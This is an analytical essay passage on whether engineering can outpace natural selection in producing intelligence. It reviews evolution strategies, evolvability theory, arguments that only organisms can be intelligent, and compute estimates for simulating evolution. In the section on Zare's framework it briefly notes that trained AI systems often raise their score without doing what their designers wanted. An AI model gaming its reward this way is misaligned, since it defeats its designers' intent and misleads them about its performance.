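The human brain expanded greatly over the past two million years, which is about 100,000 generations of 20 years. At Worden's limit, selection could have added no more than 100,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes, over that period. Even at 600 bits per generation, it could have added only about 7 megabytes. A naive estimate in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) puts the whole human genome at 49 megabytes or more. Worden concludes that the human brain must contain very little new design information compared with what the mammalian brain already contained.

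This is somewhat encouraging for an engineer who already has something equivalent to an ape's brain, but even a short message can be hard to find. Trying every twelve-digit combination, for example, would take a trillion attempts.

### What a gradient adds

Natural selection scores an animal as a whole, while gradient descent scores each parameter separately, using only a few times as much computation as running the network once. To see how much this helps, suppose an engineer has no gradient and must rely on random trials.

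Let a function of *n* parameters be linear near the present setting, with gradient *g*. The engineer nudges all the parameters at once in a random direction *u*, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each parameter, and measures how much the score changes. The change is *g·u*. A sensible estimate of the gradient is then (*g·u*)*u*: move along *u* if the score rose, backwards if it fell, and further if it changed a lot. On average this estimate equals *g* exactly. But its expected squared length is

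(*n* + 2)|*g*|²,

because the direction of *g* contributes 3|*g*|² and each of the other *n* − 1 directions contributes |*g*|². In a network with a billion parameters, the estimate is therefore typically about 30,000 times as long as the true gradient, and almost all of that length points in irrelevant directions.

Averaging *N* independent trials reduces the expected squared error to (*n* + 1)|*g*|²/*N*, so it takes about *n* trials to bring the error down to the size of the gradient. On this calculation, random search needs about a billion trials to do roughly what gradient descent does in one step. Evolution had no gradient, and for decades this arithmetic seemed to rule out a similar search for large networks.

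Two teams have since trained large models by this kind of random trial. Their method, called evolution strategies, makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, scores them, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to adjust all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters. With only 30 copies per step, they beat the usual reinforcement learning methods on a number puzzle. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies on networks with a few million parameters at most.

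Qiu and colleagues suggest that so few trials may be enough because the models have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a good solution can be reached by moving their parameters in a small number of directions. Aghajanyan and colleagues had found evidence for this in 2020. They adapted a language model to one task by adjusting 200 numbers, which a fixed random projection spread across all the model's parameters, and got 90% of the performance of adjusting every parameter.

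A simple extension of the calculation shows why this matters. A random nudge only does harm if the score is sensitive to it. Suppose that the score curves equally in *k* directions, which include the gradient, and is flat in all the others. With the best choice of step length, *N* random trials then achieve on average

*N*/(*N* + *k* + 1)

of the progress of an exact gradient step. The total number of parameters has dropped out. With 30 trials and 200 sensitive directions the fraction is 13%, whether the network has a million parameters or a trillion. Real networks are not this tidy, but the calculation shows that counting parameters can badly overstate how hard the search is.

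*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reduces the memory and computation each trial needs. A large network consists mostly of big tables of numbers, and giving every copy its own full table of noise takes too much of both. Sarkar and colleagues instead make the noise for each table by multiplying two thin tables together. Each copy then explores only a narrow set of changes, but the average over many copies isn't limited in this way. With this method they matched a standard reinforcement learning technique at improving a model's reasoning. They also trained a small language model from scratch in whole-number arithmetic, where ordinary gradients are not available.

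That last experiment, though, used populations as large as 262,144, compared with 30 for Qiu and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues started with models that gradient descent had already trained on vast amounts of text, which may be why a few directions were enough. Their result shows that random search can finish training such a model with little computation, but not that it could do all of the training with similarly little.

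Evolution strategies also have an advantage over animal populations. The program records the noise added to every copy and uses all the scores, including the worst, to calculate the next update. A wolf that dies before breeding affects the next generation only by leaving no offspring in it.

### What selection can learn

Selection may also be unable to find some designs in a reasonable time. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, turned this into a mathematical question in *Evolvability*, which he first circulated in 2006. He treats an organism as a rule for responding to conditions, for example by making certain proteins when certain chemicals are present. Every set of conditions has an ideal response, and an organism's performance is how closely its responses match the ideal ones, averaged over the conditions it meets.

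In each generation, the organism has a limited number of possible mutants. Each mutant meets a limited number of situations, which gives a rough measure of its performance. One that is clearly better than the current organism takes over, or one that is about as good if none is clearly better. A type of behaviour is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal while the numbers of generations, mutants and situations grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

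Vitaly Feldman, another computer scientist, proved in *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) that such a process can evolve a type of behaviour if and only if a learner could acquire it by asking only how well a given rule agrees with the right answers on average. The learner gets approximate replies and never sees a particular case with its correct answer.

A general learner sees individual cases, and this can make an enormous difference. Suppose that an organism receives 50 signals, each on or off at random, and should respond only when an odd number of signals in some secret group are on. A rule based on any other group will be right exactly half the time, even if that group differs from the right one by a single signal. Every wrong group therefore gets the same score, so selection cannot approach the right one by gradual improvement. It can find it only by chance, among about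 10<sup>15</sup> possibilities. A learner that sees individual cases can treat each one as an equation and will usually find the group from fewer than 60 of them.

This example is artificial, and no known part of intelligence depends on solving it. Feldman later proved, in 2011, that the same gap exists for a more ordinary task, acquiring rules of the form "respond when all of these signals are on." A general learner can acquire these rules easily, but under Valiant's original way of scoring performance, no single evolutionary process can do so efficiently for every possible mix of conditions.

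Valiant's model lets mutation follow any procedure that a computer could run quickly, and Feldman's proof uses this freedom to build mutations that in effect carry out a learning program. Real mutations are much less organized, so the theorem is better at showing what selection can't do than what animals could have evolved. Gradient descent, one of engineers' usual tools, also does badly on the secret-group problem, and a gradient averaged over many examples is itself a kind of agreement score. But someone who recognizes that the problem is one of algebra can solve it quickly.

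### What engineers add

Engineers can do several things that selection can't, such as recognizing the kind of problem they face and, as Turing mentioned, tracing a weakness to its cause. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that because engineers partly understand their designs, they can predict what a change will do and make much larger changes than selection can. Aircraft improved partly by trial and error and partly because designers understood aerodynamics.

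Engineers can also work through stages that don't function. A half-built aeroplane can sit in a hangar for years, but an evolving lineage has to survive and reproduce in every generation. If a design needs twenty parts and is useless with nineteen, an engineer can make all twenty before trying it. Such a design could evolve only if each part was first useful in some other way or spread by luck.

Another advantage of engineering is that designers can borrow from unrelated designs. A company can copy a competitor's idea within weeks, but an octopus can't acquire a useful gene from a crow. Boudry and Friederich point out that genes do cross between lineages in nature, commonly among bacteria and occasionally in plants and animals. In technology this is routine, so a product's ancestry soon includes many lineages.

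Engineers can also test a design in a model. If a calculation shows that a bridge would collapse, they lose only an afternoon's work. But models leave things out, and an engineer who trusts a bad one may confidently make mistakes that natural selection would have eliminated, because it tests everything in the real world.

None of these abilities guarantees progress. Harris shows this with a model in which machines design their successors and people decide how many copies of each to run. He replaces random mutation with a tree of possible programs, in which each program produces each of its successors with a certain probability. There are about 7 × 10<sup>2408239965311</sup> possible programs that fit in a terabyte of memory, so many that a design never comes up twice, and nearly all of them would crash or do nothing. In this model fitness need not rise and can even fall towards zero, because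 all the successors a program can produce may be bad.

If fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, one whose descendants are all identical to it, then fitness converges on the highest value the process can reach. Locking resembles an engineer's habit of keeping the last version that worked. Harris's programs can't learn from one another, which leaves out much of what makes real engineering fast. He also notes that a less fit design may be a necessary step to later success, and engineers can learn from selection on that point.

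### What selection does better

An engineer needs a goal, but rewarding designs for getting closer to it can keep a search from reaching it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze where the robots had to move away from the exit before they could reach it. When they rewarded robots for ending up close to the exit, the robots kept running into a dead end beside it, and 3 runs out of 40 succeeded. When they ignored the exit and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, 39 out of 40 succeeded.

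Natural selection did not aim at human intelligence. It preserved worms, fish and insects because they could survive and reproduce, and some of what survived turned out to be a step towards something else. Feathers, for example, covered dinosaurs that couldn't fly, so an engineer aiming at flight would have had no reason to develop them. Searching this widely is inefficient, since nearly all of those lineages came nowhere near human intelligence, and a search that simply rewards novelty would soon get lost in a space of possible designs much bigger than a maze. But engineers who all pursue the same target can abandon a good idea because its first version scores badly.

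Selection also works without anyone understanding the result. In MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson described a tradeoff between designed and evolved systems. Designed systems are predictable and have parts that people can understand and reuse, but they break easily and had so far solved only simple problems. Evolved systems are resilient, but it is hard to explain how they work, improve their internal parts or reuse those parts in other systems. He gave the example of a program evolved by the computer scientist Danny Hillis that sorted numbers well, though its code made no sense to a reader.

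Jurvetson's column is an opinion piece, and the distinction it makes has not held up well. Networks trained by gradient descent, without a population or selection for survival, are also hard to understand. The difficulty seems to come from letting a score shape the details, whichever procedure is used. Engineers who train networks have accepted the obscurity that Jurvetson associated with evolution so that they don't have to write the solution themselves.

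### Is engineering a form of evolution?

If engineers also try variations and keep what works, perhaps they only repeat evolution's process faster. The psychologist Donald Campbell made the classic case for this view in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (1960), arguing that every real gain in knowledge comes from blindly producing variations, selecting among them and keeping the results. He called a variation blind if whoever produces it doesn't know in advance whether it will succeed, so a blind variation need not be random.

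Campbell knew that people rarely search this crudely. A sighted person looks around a room instead of bumping into the furniture, and an engineer calculates whether a bridge will stand before building it. Campbell argued that these shortcuts contain knowledge gained from earlier blind trials, and that they replace physical trials with safer and easier ones, such as looking or calculating.

Campbell's claim is partly right, because at the edge of what anyone knows, nobody can say which idea will work, and people have to try things. But the claim is close to true by definition, since someone who already knew which idea would succeed wouldn't be discovering anything. It also doesn't specify how many blind trials remain after engineers have applied existing knowledge, and whether they can go faster than evolution depends on that number. Gradient descent is hard to reconcile with the claim, because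 each step is a correction calculated from the last error, and Campbell said that blind variations are not corrections of this kind. He could reply that the people who invented gradient descent found it by trial, but that would make only its invention evolutionary, not the billions of steps it takes.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, unequal success and inheritance. But dog breeding and the market for toasters meet them too, because the conditions don't restrict where the variation comes from or who does the selecting. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A typical Darwinian process copies accurately, makes small undirected changes, passes features only from parents to offspring, and improves step by step, with similar designs usually having similar success. AI development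 differs because developers make large leaps, borrow from other designs and, above all, direct the process with foresight.

They compare present AI systems to domesticated animals, because people control which ones get copied. Foresight can guide both which changes are proposed and which are kept, and they think its role in deciding what to keep matters more for what kind of creature results. That is probably right for their question, which is whether AI systems will become selfish. For the speed of the search, foresight in proposing changes looks at least as important, because a breeder who chooses well among random puppies still has to wait for one with the right traits to be born.

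In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026), an independent researcher, tries to settle the matter with data from 935 ablation experiments in 161 publications. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component of a network and measure the effect, much as geneticists disable a gene. Of the 568 complete removals, 68% made the network worse, 19% made little difference and 13% made it better. Spiro reports that the distribution of effects has the same shape as that of mutations in fruit flies and yeast, that new architectures appeared in bursts, and that separate groups invented the same features several times. The main difference is the share of helpful changes, which is between 1% and 6% in the organisms he compares. He takes the 13% to measure the advantage of directed search over blind search.

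That figure can't support the argument. Researchers usually run ablations to show that the parts of a finished design are needed, so the figure measures how often a finished network would be better off without one of its parts, not how often engineers' new ideas succeed. It also depends on how Spiro gathered the data. He collected 140 of the experiments by hand, and none of those changes helped. Every helpful case is among the 795 that a language model extracted from papers. Spiro argues that the hand-collected set was the biased one, and he may be right, but the two sets differ so much that somebody would need to check the extracted cases before relying on them.

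The match in shape is also weak evidence. For most of the organisms, Spiro had no measurements of individual mutations, so he generated artificial samples from published summaries to compare with the networks. He also rescaled the curves first, which removes differences in their average and spread. One measure of shape is 0.65 for the networks. Spiro says this falls within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is above that range. The only three organisms he gives estimates for range from about 0.2 to 0.4.

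Spiro also acknowledges that computer scientists read one another's papers, so their inventions are less independent than traits that evolved separately in birds and octopuses. He grants that removing parts from a Boeing 737 or a large piece of software might give a similar curve, since most parts of any complicated working system serve a purpose. He thinks the three patterns together are harder to explain this way. But bursts of new designs followed by a slowdown are common when people exploit a new idea, and his record contains only 125 architectures over about a dozen years.

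Even perfect data would not show that engineers search as evolution does. Spiro attributes the matching statistics to the landscape of possible designs, regardless of how it is searched. If so, a blind search and a well-informed one would leave similar records, and we would need other evidence to find out how many attempts each took.

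## Arguments that only life or evolution can produce intelligence

Comparing how fast evolution and engineers search assumes that both can produce intelligence. Some biologists, philosophers and computer scientists argue that programmers can't produce human-like intelligence however long they search, either because living things can do something that no program can or because the problem is too hard for any feasible computation.

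### New uses for old objects

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, whether helpful or harmful. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug. A person can drink from it, a rodent can hide behind it and an insect can land on it. The mug's affordances therefore depend on the animal as well as the mug.

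Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their case on how organisms find new affordances. People use a screwdriver to turn screws, but also to open paint cans, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Roli and colleagues claim that nobody could list all its uses in advance, because they depend on the user's changing goals and circumstances. They call the number of uses indefinite, meaning unknowable beforehand but not necessarily infinite. We also can't deduce one use from another. Somebody who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight can't work out from this that its corners will crack coconuts.

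Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires finding and exploiting new affordances.
2. Nobody can list in advance all the affordances that an organism might find.
3. An algorithm can use only the objects, properties and operations that its program defines, and whatever follows from them.
4. Organisms can therefore find affordances that no algorithm can.
5. So some behaviour of organisms is not computable, and no algorithm can be fully intelligent in the general sense.

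An algorithm here is any procedure that a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could carry out. Roli and colleagues compare a program to a box of Lego. The bricks fit together in a vast number of ways, but only those their shape allows. Someone with a cutter and tape can make pieces of any shape, so nobody can specify the pieces beforehand.

They think a robot would have the same trouble in the physical world. Suppose it has to open a coconut using only an engine block. It might discover by moving at random that the block is hard and sharp, but it can't know that this matters and that the block sliding to the left doesn't. If success takes several such discoveries, and none of them brings a measurable improvement, the robot has no gradient to follow and must rely on luck. If the programmer tells it about hard corners and coconuts, the robot hasn't discovered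 anything itself.

Roli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution inside a computer, arguing that digital organisms can exploit only the opportunities that the program implicitly contains. If they are right, repeating evolution in a computer would also fail to produce intelligence.

### From "cannot be listed" to "cannot be computed"

The fourth step doesn't follow from the second and third. A program can produce results that its programmer never listed. For example, a simulation of the physics of plastic would let somebody cut a simulated Lego brick in half, even if the programmer had never thought of cutting. Roli and colleagues allow for this when they grant that an algorithm can use whatever follows from its definitions. They would therefore need to show that new uses can't follow from any description of the world, however detailed, but they show only that a list of known uses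 is a bad description.

In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) argue that set theory can't capture affordances, and that we therefore can't use any mathematics built on sets to deduce how life will evolve. But deducing the course of evolution is much harder than taking part in it, and crows take part without being able to deduce it.

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, makes the difference precise with a model that has one visible digit and an endless row of hidden digits, each 0 or 1. At every step, a control process either copies one hidden digit into the visible place or sets the visible digit to 0. Predicting the visible digit requires knowing a hidden digit only if the control process will copy it.

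Palessandro then lets the control process run every possible computer program, switching between them after each step, with the *n*th program given the number *n* as input. When the *n*th program stops, the control process copies the *n*th hidden digit. That digit will therefore matter at some point if and only if the *n*th program eventually stops, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. Yet anyone can compute what the system does at each step.

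Palessandro doesn't discuss AI, but the model is a counterexample to the inference Roli and colleagues need, that a system can't be algorithmic if nobody can say in advance, for every variable, whether it will matter. The model has that unpredictability, yet an algorithm runs it. Roli and colleagues could reply that Palessandro fixes the list of possible variables beforehand, whereas in nature the list is open. Palessandro also examines that kind of openness. In an infinite system, no vocabulary can cover every conceivable grouping of the states, but nearly all of those groupings have no apparent physical meaning. In a finite deterministic system with known rules, both obstacles disappear in principle, although working out the answer could take impractically long.

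The physical Church-Turing thesis also gives a general reason to doubt that organisms do anything uncomputable. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* sets out the thesis, which in its strong form holds that a computer could re-create any physical process. Organisms are physical, so if the thesis is true, a computer could in principle reproduce their behaviour, including the discovery of new uses for a screwdriver. Nobody has proved the thesis. Mathematicians have described machines that could compute things a Turing machine can't, but building them seems physically impossible. Anyone who says that crows can compute such things should be able to identify the process in a crow that does it, and the affordance argument doesn't identify one.

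A newer theorem avoids some of these problems by assuming more. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension (2026)* considers a system that keeps adding new distinctions to the ones it already makes, where each addition contains information that can't be compressed into the system's history. It shows that no fixed and closed architecture can do this by itself. This is consistent with a short fixed program generating endless complexity. The result follows largely from the assumption about new information, since a closed program that follows fixed rules has no source of it. Robots with cameras and people are not closed, because they take in information from outside.

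It is hard to say what would count as evidence against Roli and colleagues' argument. They answer the objection that a neural network can find correlations nobody told it about by saying that its designers implicitly fixed what it could find when they chose the data and the score. But they could give that answer whatever a machine discovered. Someone could equally say that a crow's brain and past experience implicitly fixed what it could do with a wire. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, take the same position on language models, which they consider unpredictable but unable to change the space of possibilities.

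Some roboticists assume the opposite. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes an architecture that would store the robot's actions together with what it perceived. The proposal assumes that insights about new uses must be computable from such memories. This is only a proposal, but a robot that could use unfamiliar objects as flexibly as a crow would be better evidence than either side has now.

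### Goals of one's own

Roli and colleagues attribute the limits of algorithms to algorithms having no goals of their own. An organism continually makes and repairs its own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis. It can fail at this and die, so some things are good for it and others bad. Roli and colleagues argue that goals arise from this difference, and that without goals nothing makes one feature of the world more relevant than another.

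Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise says that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. *Naturalizing relevance realization* extends the argument to the ability to judge what is relevant, and holds that no algorithm can fully capture this ability. Jaeger still defended this contrast between organisms and AI in July 2026, on the podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*.

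Roli and colleagues make a weak claim when they say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, with no actions that come from the history of its internal organization. A forum post, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, replies that this last phrase seems to be an obscure way of saying "memory", and that language models have plenty of memory in their trained parameters. The reply answers this claim but doesn't address self-maintenance, which language models do lack.

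Whether intelligence needs self-maintenance depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Roli and colleagues include choosing one's own goals in general intelligence, so a machine that did every human job on request would not qualify, though it would under a definition based on competence. Animals don't choose all their goals either, since they evolved hunger and fear. Roli and colleagues also concede that powerful AI with quite general abilities may be possible, and they take seriously the objection that observers might be unable to tell it from a true agent. They answer that their account of agency explains more about living things, such as how they repair themselves. That may be a good reason for a biologist to accept the account, but an engineer who wants competence can also accept it and keep trying to build competent machines.

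They also suggest that engineers might get the rest by building robots out of living cells, which would not be bound by the limits of algorithms. So even if only a self-maintaining system can be intelligent, evolution need not be the only way to make one.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025) that mathematical limits prevent machines from equaling human intelligence. Their first premise is that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the nervous system, including the brain. Their second is that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer.

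Complex systems in this sense take in energy, change how their parts interact, and depend on their surroundings and past. Even if someone could write the equations describing such a system, they would be impossible to solve. Landgrebe and Smith argue that fitting a statistical model to data doesn't help, because the system keeps changing, so a sample of its past behaviour isn't representative of what it will do next.

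This is a serious objection to brain emulation, which needs an accurate model of a brain. It's less clear that other routes need one. Evolution produced brains without modelling anything, and breeders produced sheepdogs without a theory of the dog's nervous system. People who train neural networks don't need a model of a brain either.

Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a trained network is also a mathematical model, and that it will fail when the world departs from its training data. But predicting what a particular brain will do is a different task from being as capable as one. People can hold a conversation even though they can't predict each other's next sentence. To be as competent as people, a machine would have to handle new situations about as well as they do, and people also learned from a past that doesn't fully represent what they will face. A proof that brains are unpredictable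 doesn't show how well machines can handle new situations, which has to be tested by experiment.

A defender could fall back on the claim that evolution produced a physical system, not a program, and that no program can have the relevant kind of complexity. This claim would need its own argument, because unpredictability alone doesn't separate brains from programs. Palessandro's model is a program, and nobody can determine its future relevant variables in general.

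### A proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, argues that nobody can find a human-like program by learning from data in a feasible amount of time. It doesn't claim that such a program is impossible. Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) sets out their theorem and disputes it.

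The theorem concerns a task called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and a human behaviour in response to it. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses suitable behaviours slightly more often than guessing would:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> contains the ones that suit the situation. If 5 behaviours out of 100 are suitable, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better than that. The margin ε may shrink as the size *n* of the situation's description grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. With *n* = 1,000, for example, a margin of one in a million could be enough. The engineer's method doesn't have to succeed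 every time. According to the theorem, even this undemanding task is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which is known to be intractable. We are given examples with yes-or-no answers and guaranteed that either a short program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to decide which is true. If we had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, we could run it on the examples and test the program it found on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and if repeated attempts failed, the second would. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, neither does AI-by-Learning.

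Guerzhoy objects that van Rooij and colleagues use "the distribution of examples" in two senses. When they introduce the task, the examples are situations and what people do in them. In the proof, the examples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Human behaviour is far more orderly than such a distribution has to be. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people respond to have the regular structure of natural images. A learner might do well on human behaviour and fail on arbitrary data, in which case the proof shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

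Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that computers can't learn to classify those photographs, which they learned to do in 2012. It would also show that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One possible way to repair the argument is to point out that people can follow algorithms whose results are extremely hard to learn from examples. For instance, a person with a secret codebook can produce messages that nobody could predict without it. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do such work on paper, and that including the intermediate steps in the data could make learning much easier. If the codebook is left out, predicting the messages is impossible, but this is uninteresting because no human observer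 could do it either.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and a better proof might still succeed. But it would have to describe human behaviour mathematically, which nobody knows how to do, and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learner to favour some patterns over others. A learner with the right structure can solve problems that a blind search can't. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to images.

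Even if the proof were sound, it would be compatible with evolution having produced human intelligence. A computer could in principle simulate variation and selection, so the proof would imply that evolution could not have solved AI-by-Learning for arbitrary examples. But evolution had no sample of human behaviour to match. It kept whatever survived, and human behaviour was one of the results. Engineers who try to copy that behaviour may therefore face a harder task than evolution did.

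Children are a bigger problem for van Rooij and colleagues' argument. A child learns to behave like the people around it from a limited number of examples, in a few years, using one brain. If learning human behaviour were intractable for every learner, children would fail too. One could reasonably reply that evolution has given children a brain suited to the task. But then the obstacle is the lack of the right starting structure, which engineers can try to supply. The theorem gives no reason to think that only evolution could find that structure.

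### Borrowing principles from life

A milder position is that engineers can build intelligence but should learn more from how organisms work. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) follows William James in defining intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. It compares systems by their "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, whereas a person can work to stabilize food prices in the next century.

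Their best evidence concerns bodies that solve problems evolution never prepared them for. Tadpoles with eyes grafted onto their tails can learn from what they see, even though the eyes connect to the spinal cord rather than the brain. Barium destroys the heads of certain flatworms, which then change the activity of a handful of genes and grow new heads that tolerate it. In newts, eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a kidney tubule. When experimenters make the cells much larger by giving them extra copies of the genome, fewer cells form the same tube, and a single enormous cell will bend around itself to form one.

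None of these animals needed new rounds of mutation and selection. Pezzulo and Levin infer that evolution discovered a general recipe for flexible problem-solving, and they propose five principles for machines:

- parts at every scale that pursue goals of their own
- growth by the assembly of active components
- continual rebuilding of abilities
- use of the body's physical constraints
- constant signalling between parts

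The experiments show that living tissue has remarkable abilities, but not that machines must acquire theirs the same way or that these principles would produce reasoning or language. The paper discloses that Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that wants to work on this kind of AI.

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, start from a fault in current machine learning. A network that learns one task and then another tends to forget the first, because gradient descent does not protect the parameters the first task needs once all the examples come from the second. The network has enough capacity for both, since it can learn them together. Engineers can mix old examples into the new training, but Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that this becomes impractical for a machine that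 encounters millions of situations over a long life. He grants that language models partly avoid the problem because their developers can collect the text in advance, but there is no comparable record of everything a household robot will encounter.

Erden and Faltings compare machine learning with the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory of evolution that combined selection with genetics but largely left out how embryos develop. Later biologists found that development affects which variations can arise and how easily organisms change. Erden and Faltings think AI needs a similar correction. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because biologists left development out of their explanations of animals, whereas engineers leave it out of the networks themselves. Only experiments can show how much that omission matters.

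Erden and Faltings go beyond analogy and present two designs for learning systems. One uses connections that regulate other connections. The other produces many variants within a single learner, keeps those that work, and links its parts loosely so that one can change without disrupting the others. Erden and Faltings say that the designs overcome several limitations of current methods. If they do, that is evidence that ideas from development can help reduce forgetting and make systems easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that gradient descent can't produce intelligence. The second design also uses variation and selection, as evolution does, though within one machine and on a scale that engineers choose.

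In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) proposes giving up gradient descent. His framework, RECLAIM, would fill a computer with small units that vary blindly and compete for a limited supply of computational energy. Nobody would reward them for good answers. Trained systems often find ways to raise their score without doing what their designers wanted, and Zare thinks his approach would prevent this. He predicts that specialization, analogical reasoning and intrinsic motivation would emerge on their own.

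These predictions come from a theoretical framework, and there are reasons to doubt them. Zare acknowledges that the energy rule is itself a designed selection criterion. Units can survive under it without being intelligent or useful to people, since most of the organisms that natural selection has preserved are microbes. Giving up gradients could also bring back the need for a large number of random trials. Zare hopes the process could work on practical timescales, which depends on how much computation it would need.

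## How much computation repeating evolution would take

People measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A computer's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the size of a job is a total, in FLOP. A machine that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a day does about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Some estimates of the computation needed to repeat evolution in a computer are rates and others are totals, so we can't compare them directly.

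### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the rate of computation by counting neurons instead of organisms, because an evolutionary algorithm usually takes more computation to score candidates than to produce them. To score a creature for intelligence, the program would plausibly have to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and thinks. They left out life before nervous systems, since engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. This excludes most organisms, since at least 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar microbes are alive today, compared with about 10<sup>19</sup> insects.

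Their calculation has four steps:

1. Give each of the 10<sup>19</sup> insects the 10<sup>5</sup> neurons of a fruit fly. This makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, which is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand each.
2. Multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10<sup>25</sup>. Humans hardly affect the count, because before agriculture they had fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons between them.
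3. Fit a billion years of evolution into one year of computing. The program then has to run a billion times faster than life, which is like simulating 10<sup>34</sup> neurons at normal speed.
4. Multiply by the cost of simulating one neuron at normal speed.

The computation needed in the last step depends on how detailed the simulation must be. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and one that reproduces its electrical behaviour realistically takes 1.2 million. Modelling the neuron's branches separately multiplies that by roughly 1,000 to 10,000. Treating whole groups of neurons as single units takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times less computation per neuron than the simple model. The simulation therefore takes between about 1 and 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per neuron.

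Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom state it as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>. Their upper bound matches their inputs, but their lower bound is a thousand times too low, since it would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second.

The difference affects their claim that a century of progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds 15 orders of magnitude and reaches 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP/s. The claim is therefore doubtful at the bottom of their stated range, but holds for the range their inputs imply.

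A year at 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s comes to a total of roughly 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP.

### The evolution anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. TAI is software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used several biological quantities, called anchors, as guides. The largest, the evolution anchor, is an estimate of all the computation that animal nervous systems have done from the first neurons to modern humans.

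She based it on nematodes, which are tiny worms. Between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> of them are alive at any time, and she took 10<sup>21</sup>. A well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so she allowed each worm 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s. Together the worms perform

10<sup>21</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s.

Seven billion people, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, perform about as much. But there have been billions of people only recently, while there have probably been similar numbers of tiny animals throughout. Cotra therefore used the worms' rate for the whole period. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, so the total is

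10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>16</sup> s = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

Cotra's estimate is close to the bottom of the range that follows from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs. The agreement only weakly supports either figure, because one calculation counts mostly insects and the other counts worms. Cotra says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She thought she might have left out some of the computation needed, such as simulating the precursors of neurons, or the DNA of early animals that had hardly any neurons.

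### The missing world

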